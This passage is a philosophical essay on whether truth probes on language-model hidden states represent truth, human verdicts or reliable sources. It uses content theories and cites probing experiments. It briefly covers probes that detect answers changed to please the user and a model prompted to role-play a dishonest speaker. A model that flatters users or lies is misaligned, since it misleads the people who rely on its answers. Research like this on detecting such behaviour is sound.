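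A related difficulty, the distality problem, is to explain why a state represents one link in a causal chain and not another. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes a brain state, and a theory must explain why that state means "dog" and not "dog-shaped pattern on the retina". In a language model, the chain runs from the printed digits through the model's own calculation to the state. The state could therefore mean "the stated number matches the result of this calculation". If the model miscalculates and the state is high for a false product, the state is wrong if it means "true" but right if it means "matches the calculation". In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving both difficulties at once "the hard problem", and they examine 8 basic probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids of them.

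### What training history would favour

Dretske had to explain how a state can be wrong, since on his definition a signal can't carry the information that $p$ when $p$ is false. He proposed that the information a state carries during a learning period fixes its content. For example, a teacher shows the learner dogs in good light until a state responds to dogs. If a fox triggers that state later, the state wrongly represents the fox as a dog.

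For a language model, the learning period would be its training on text. The probe's training comes afterwards and determines only which state the researcher reads, so it can't give that state its content.

During training, a model improves by predicting what people wrote. Suppose truth and human verdict agree on 990 of 1,000 statements, and the other ten are misconceptions that the writers share. A state that follows verdicts helps to predict all 1,000, while one that follows truth helps with 990. A theory on which a state's content depends on what made it useful in training would then narrowly favour "people call this true". Testing on unjudged claims happens after training, so it can't change this. On such a theory, a high value of the state for a correct product that no one has judged would count as an error, because people haven't called it true.

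Two things count against this verdict reading. The training text also contains calculations, tables and program outputs that nobody has commented on. Tracking correctness helps to predict these, whereas tracking verdicts doesn't. (Rewards from an automatic checker could similarly favour "what a checker would accept".)

Learning periods in general also pose a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a learner who sees a fox just after training ends and mistakes it for a dog. If the fox had appeared just before training ended, it would have triggered the same state, so we could say that the learner had acquired "dog or fox" all along. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights don't change between the end of training and the test. If it separates correct products from false ones in the test, it would also have done so on the last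 day of training. So even on a historical theory, the result is evidence that the model had learned something broader than "people call this true".

The history therefore gives the verdict reading some support. How much depends on what made the state useful, which researchers can rarely find out for a single direction in a large model.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to history. According to Cohen, his 1990 version gives a state the content $p$ if three conditions hold:

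1. It is a law that instances of $p$ cause the state.
2. Instances of $p$ sometimes do cause it.
3. Anything else that causes the state does so only because instances of $p$ do.

The third condition is what Fodor calls asymmetric dependence. Foxes trigger the dog state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still trigger it.

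Two links lead to a truth probe's high state, one from a claim being true and the other from people calling it true. The state means "true" if the verdict link depends on the truth link and the truth link doesn't depend on the verdict link. Success on unjudged claims supports only the second condition, because it shows the truth link working where there is no verdict.

The other half needs a different experiment. A researcher could add to the prompt that a group of people accepts the stated product, and check whether the state rises. It might rise only because the group's acceptance is evidence that the product is correct. To test this, the researcher could add that the group accepts equations at random. If the group's acceptance then stops raising the state, but correct products still score above incorrect ones, verdicts seem to affect the state only as evidence of truth. If acceptance still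 raises the state, the state has two independent causes, and under Fodor's conditions it represents neither truth nor acceptance. Changing the prompt is only a rough substitute for breaking a law, but it does test whether the effect of verdicts depends on the effect of truth.

Fodor's condition is about how the links depend on one another now, not which came first. A child may learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, and the word still means the animal, because pictures wouldn't prompt the word now if aardvarks didn't. In the same way, a model could have learned about truth only from human verdicts and still have a state that means "true". This is the main difference between Fodor's theory and one that relies on a learning period, and it makes Fodor's theory more favorable to truth probes.

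One objection to this account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a microelectrode could trigger the dog state whether or not dogs do, which violates the third condition. The objection is unusually concrete for language models because researchers do something similar whenever they write a value directly into a hidden state, as Marks and Tegmark did when they made a model treat false translations as true. Taken literally, the third condition would then fail for any state that a researcher can edit. A defender could count only causes that reach the state through the text the model reads, though this looks ad hoc.

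### Claims that could not have been otherwise

These theories face a more basic objection when applied to unjudged claims. The product of 7,438 and 2,961 is 22,023,918, and it couldn't have been anything else. Philosophers call such a fact necessary, meaning that it holds in every possible world, or every way things could have been. The output of a fixed program is also necessary, given the rules of its programming language, although whether a particular computer prints that output isn't, because the hardware can fail. The value of a chess position under fixed rules and the number of ways to colour a given graph are necessary too.

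Dretske's second condition requires that $p$ had a probability below 1 before the signal arrived. A necessary truth has an objective probability of 1, so no state can carry the information that the product is 22,023,918. Requiring only that the state raise the probability doesn't help, since nothing can raise it above 1. A state also can't covary with this fact, since it would have to differ according to whether the fact holds, and the fact always holds.

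The sentence does vary. A claim drawn at random from matched pairs has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose the state is high for 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. A high state then raises the probability that the sentence is true from 50% to 95%. A counterfactual about the text also holds. If the page had contained 22,025,898 instead, the state would have been low. So the state can carry the information that this sentence is true, but not the information that the product is that number.

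This repair creates a problem for an informational theory, because it makes the probabilities depend on how someone chose the sentences. If only 1% of the claims were true, the same high state would raise the probability of truth to just 16%. The AUROC would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the share of true claims. Dretske wanted information to rest on objective probabilities, and a researcher's choice of test items is a poor basis for those.

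The content also changes, because "This sentence is true" is about a sentence, whereas "7,438 × 2,961 = 22,023,918" is about numbers. A model that represents the first content still needs other parts of its hidden state to represent what the sentence is about. This is tolerable for truth probes, because researchers hope to find a mark of truth that is the same whatever the sentence is about.

The most serious problem is that some readings necessarily agree. In arithmetic, "this is true", "a calculator that never errs would show this" and "a person who never slips would accept this" apply to the same sentences in every possible world. Cohen points out that Dretske's theory fails badly in such cases. It excludes from a state's content any information that follows from other information the state carries, so when two pieces of information each follow from the other, it excludes both. Fodor's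 theory can't separate the readings either, since nobody can break the state's link to one and keep its link to the other. Testing more claims or matching them better won't help. To separate these readings, a researcher has to look beyond correlations, for example at how the model uses the state.

Causal theories have an extra difficulty, because numbers don't cause anything. The digits on the page affect the hidden state, but the correctness of the product doesn't. Defenders usually reply that causation is sufficient for content but not necessary, and that mathematical terms get their meaning another way, perhaps from their relations to other terms. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, distinguishes theories on which a state's function is to be caused by something from theories on which its function is to covary with it. Only the second kind allows a state to be about arithmetic, and only if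 covariation across sentences counts.

### From arithmetic to facts about the world

A probe that succeeds on necessary claims could still fail on empirical ones, which are about how the world happens to be. A multiplication sentence contains everything needed to settle it, but a model gets the information that Paris is in France only from what people wrote. The fact reaches the hidden state through people's judgement and then through text, so the distality problem applies. Human judgement isn't a link in the chain for unjudged products, and success on them can't show which link the state represents when it is.

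Success on multiplication would still be some evidence that the probe detects truth in claims about cities, rather than how widely they are reported. The probe learned its direction from city claims alone, so if it also works on multiplication, the model must represent the results of multiplication along the same direction as remembered facts. It would be odd, though not impossible, for a single direction to represent "follows by calculation" for multiplication and "widely reported" for cities.

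Ying and colleagues found good transfer between definitions, logical inferences and empirical facts, which makes a shared content more plausible. Definitions and logical inferences are necessary truths and empirical facts aren't, so that difference doesn't seem to prevent transfer in itself. But people can easily judge all of these statements, so human verdicts could also explain the transfer.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether some directions work on more kinds of statement than others. They trained a probe on all their kinds of statement, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions worked on every kind, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After removing the broad directions, they found others that worked on one kind of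 statement and were near chance on the rest. In a separate experiment, they erased the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The retrained probes transferred to some other kinds of truth but not to all of them.

A probe that works on both cities and products may be reading a direction that represents truth in every subject, or one that does so in those two but not in others. Ying and colleagues found several general directions at right angles to one another, so even a model that represents truth well may not have a single truth direction.

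Further training can also change what a direction covers. Probes trained on four of the kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please the user in the original version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. So a result from one version may not hold for the other.

Some claims lie between arithmetic and ordinary facts. One example is the claim that, of four small towns, the first two are farther apart than the last two. A computer can check this from the towns' coordinates. The answer depends on where people happened to build the towns, so it isn't necessary in the way an arithmetic result is. The model would have to learn the locations from human text, but probably nobody has ever compared the two distances. If the probe also ranked such claims correctly, there would be much less reason to think its success was limited to mathematics.

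### Four requirements for a belief

Even without a complete theory of content, one can ask whether a state functions as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

The proposal grew out of an earlier paper in which Herrmann and Levinstein tested existing truth probes. One set of probes had done well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They concluded that the probes hadn't found truth. They also argued that better data would only partly help, because researchers have to use settled claims, for which truth coincides with properties such as "true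 and easily verifiable online" or "accepted by the scientific community".

Accuracy means getting claims right when the researcher knows the answer and the model should too. Unjudged claims extend this test to cases where those rival properties don't coincide with truth, since nobody can look up the product of two random eight-digit numbers online. Success would therefore be better evidence that the model represents truth than the same score on ordinary facts. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest using claims that the model couldn't know, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Products far beyond the model's ability could serve the same purpose, since a belief-like state shouldn't give them confident scores.

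Coherence means that the scores fit together logically and don't depend on wording. A good AUROC is almost no evidence of coherence, because a probe could rank every matched pair correctly and still give a high score to both "The product is 22,023,918" and "The product is not 22,023,918". To test coherence, a researcher could negate the claims, swap the two factors, join two products with "and", or restate the multiplication as a division. These variants are easy to generate, and a computer can label all of them.

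A probe can fail when statements are reworded, even if their subject stays the same. Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's results with a classifier that uses only a statement's words, not the model's hidden states. After training on "larger than" statements, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The hidden-state probe was right 7% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and 55% for the 70B version. The 13B probe did little better than the word-only classifier, so it would clearly fail the coherence requirement, however well it scored on "larger than" statements.

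Uniformity means that the same way of reading a model's internal state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation that works for relations between numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this criterion. A probe trained on claims about cities does well on it if the probe works on long products, particularly if it also works on program outputs and chess positions.

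Use means that the model's output depends on the state. Success on unjudged claims is no evidence of use, because a probe can read information that doesn't affect the output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone who wants to save money and is choosing between record players for $50 and $75. If a researcher pushes the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the $75 player as cheaper, the model apparently uses the state. A similar test for an unjudged claim could make the choice depend on whether the result of a long multiplication exceeds some limit. Such tests are more informative than checking whether the model's answer changes from "True" to "False", because pushing the state along the direction for probable text also moved that answer in Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

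The requirement that the model use the direction a probe finds may be the hardest to meet. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the internal computation of Llama 8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer over a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be good for monitoring a model but not for controlling it, perhaps because a probe can read a mixture of specific directions that the model never uses as a whole.

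The effects are small and may have another explanation, since the general direction also captured differences related to pleasing the user, which don't help with factual questions. Still, a probe needs a general direction to carry over from cities to products, so these results give some reason to expect a state that is accurate and uniform but that the model hardly uses. Herrmann and Levinstein would regard such a state as less belief-like, even if it helped detect false claims.

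### Truth or a reliable source

The state might also mark text as coming from a reliable source. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to group writers who tend to be truthful into a "truthful persona", because these writers share other features such as a formal style. A model could then tell true text from false by recognising this persona, without any separate notion of truth.

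Some of their evidence comes from Alpaca, an early chat model. Before Alpaca began answering a TruthfulQA question, a linear probe on its hidden states predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. The probe had no answer to assess yet, so it was probably detecting something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it. Training Alpaca on truthful answers also raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. A shared persona would explain this, but Alpaca might also have just learned to say "no" more often, which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

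To control what the model learned, Joshi and colleagues trained a small four-layer model from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of a speaker. Each operator was an invented symbol with two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random as the true meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 would be 5 and the false answer would be 1.

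In one version of the training data, two speakers mostly used the true meaning of every operator and two mostly used the false one. In the other, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of speakers was truthful in general. The researchers trained a probe at the equals sign to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, and tested it on operators the probe hadn't seen in training.

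The probe scored higher, and its scores varied less between runs, when the data contained a truthful group. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model's states can distinguish truth from falsehood only if such a group exists, but the experiment doesn't show that the information was absent without one. The probe also predicted whether an answer the model had yet to write would be truthful, which is a different task from judging a finished equation.

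The design also favours their hypothesis. Each operator's true meaning was random, so only the speakers connected truth for one operator with truth for another. Real multiplication has one standard meaning, and its results are consistent with each other. For instance, dividing a product by one factor gives the other. A model trained on real text could use this consistency to recognise correct equations even if no writer were reliable about everything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can represent reliable speakers when it has little other evidence of what is true, but not that ordinary models represent truth this way.

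Another of their results suggests that a model can represent the right answer regardless of who is speaking. They trained one probe to read the true answer and another to read the false answer, both at the equals sign. Even for the speaker who was usually wrong, the first probe found the true answer 93% of the time, compared with 48% for a control answer from an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both answers and then output the one that fit the speaker.

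A state that tracks whether a source is reliable could still distinguish true from false claims in matched pairs that no human has judged. The model would have to calculate the product, detect that the stated result is wrong, and infer that the writer is unreliable. A high score would therefore show that the model had done the calculation, but not whether the resulting state represented the equation's truth or the writer's reliability.

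One dataset used by Ying and colleagues gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. They asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe that followed literal truth should have had an AUROC close to 0, and one that followed the user's expectations should have had one close to 1. The actual AUROC was about 0.55, which fits neither. A state that depends partly on the speaker would explain this, but so would an ordinary truth direction disrupted by the unusual prompt.

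A researcher could test the source reading more directly by having the model read several unjudged false products from one writer, then a true sentence about a city from the same writer. The state should be high again at the end of the true sentence if it is about the claim, but stay low if it is about the writer.
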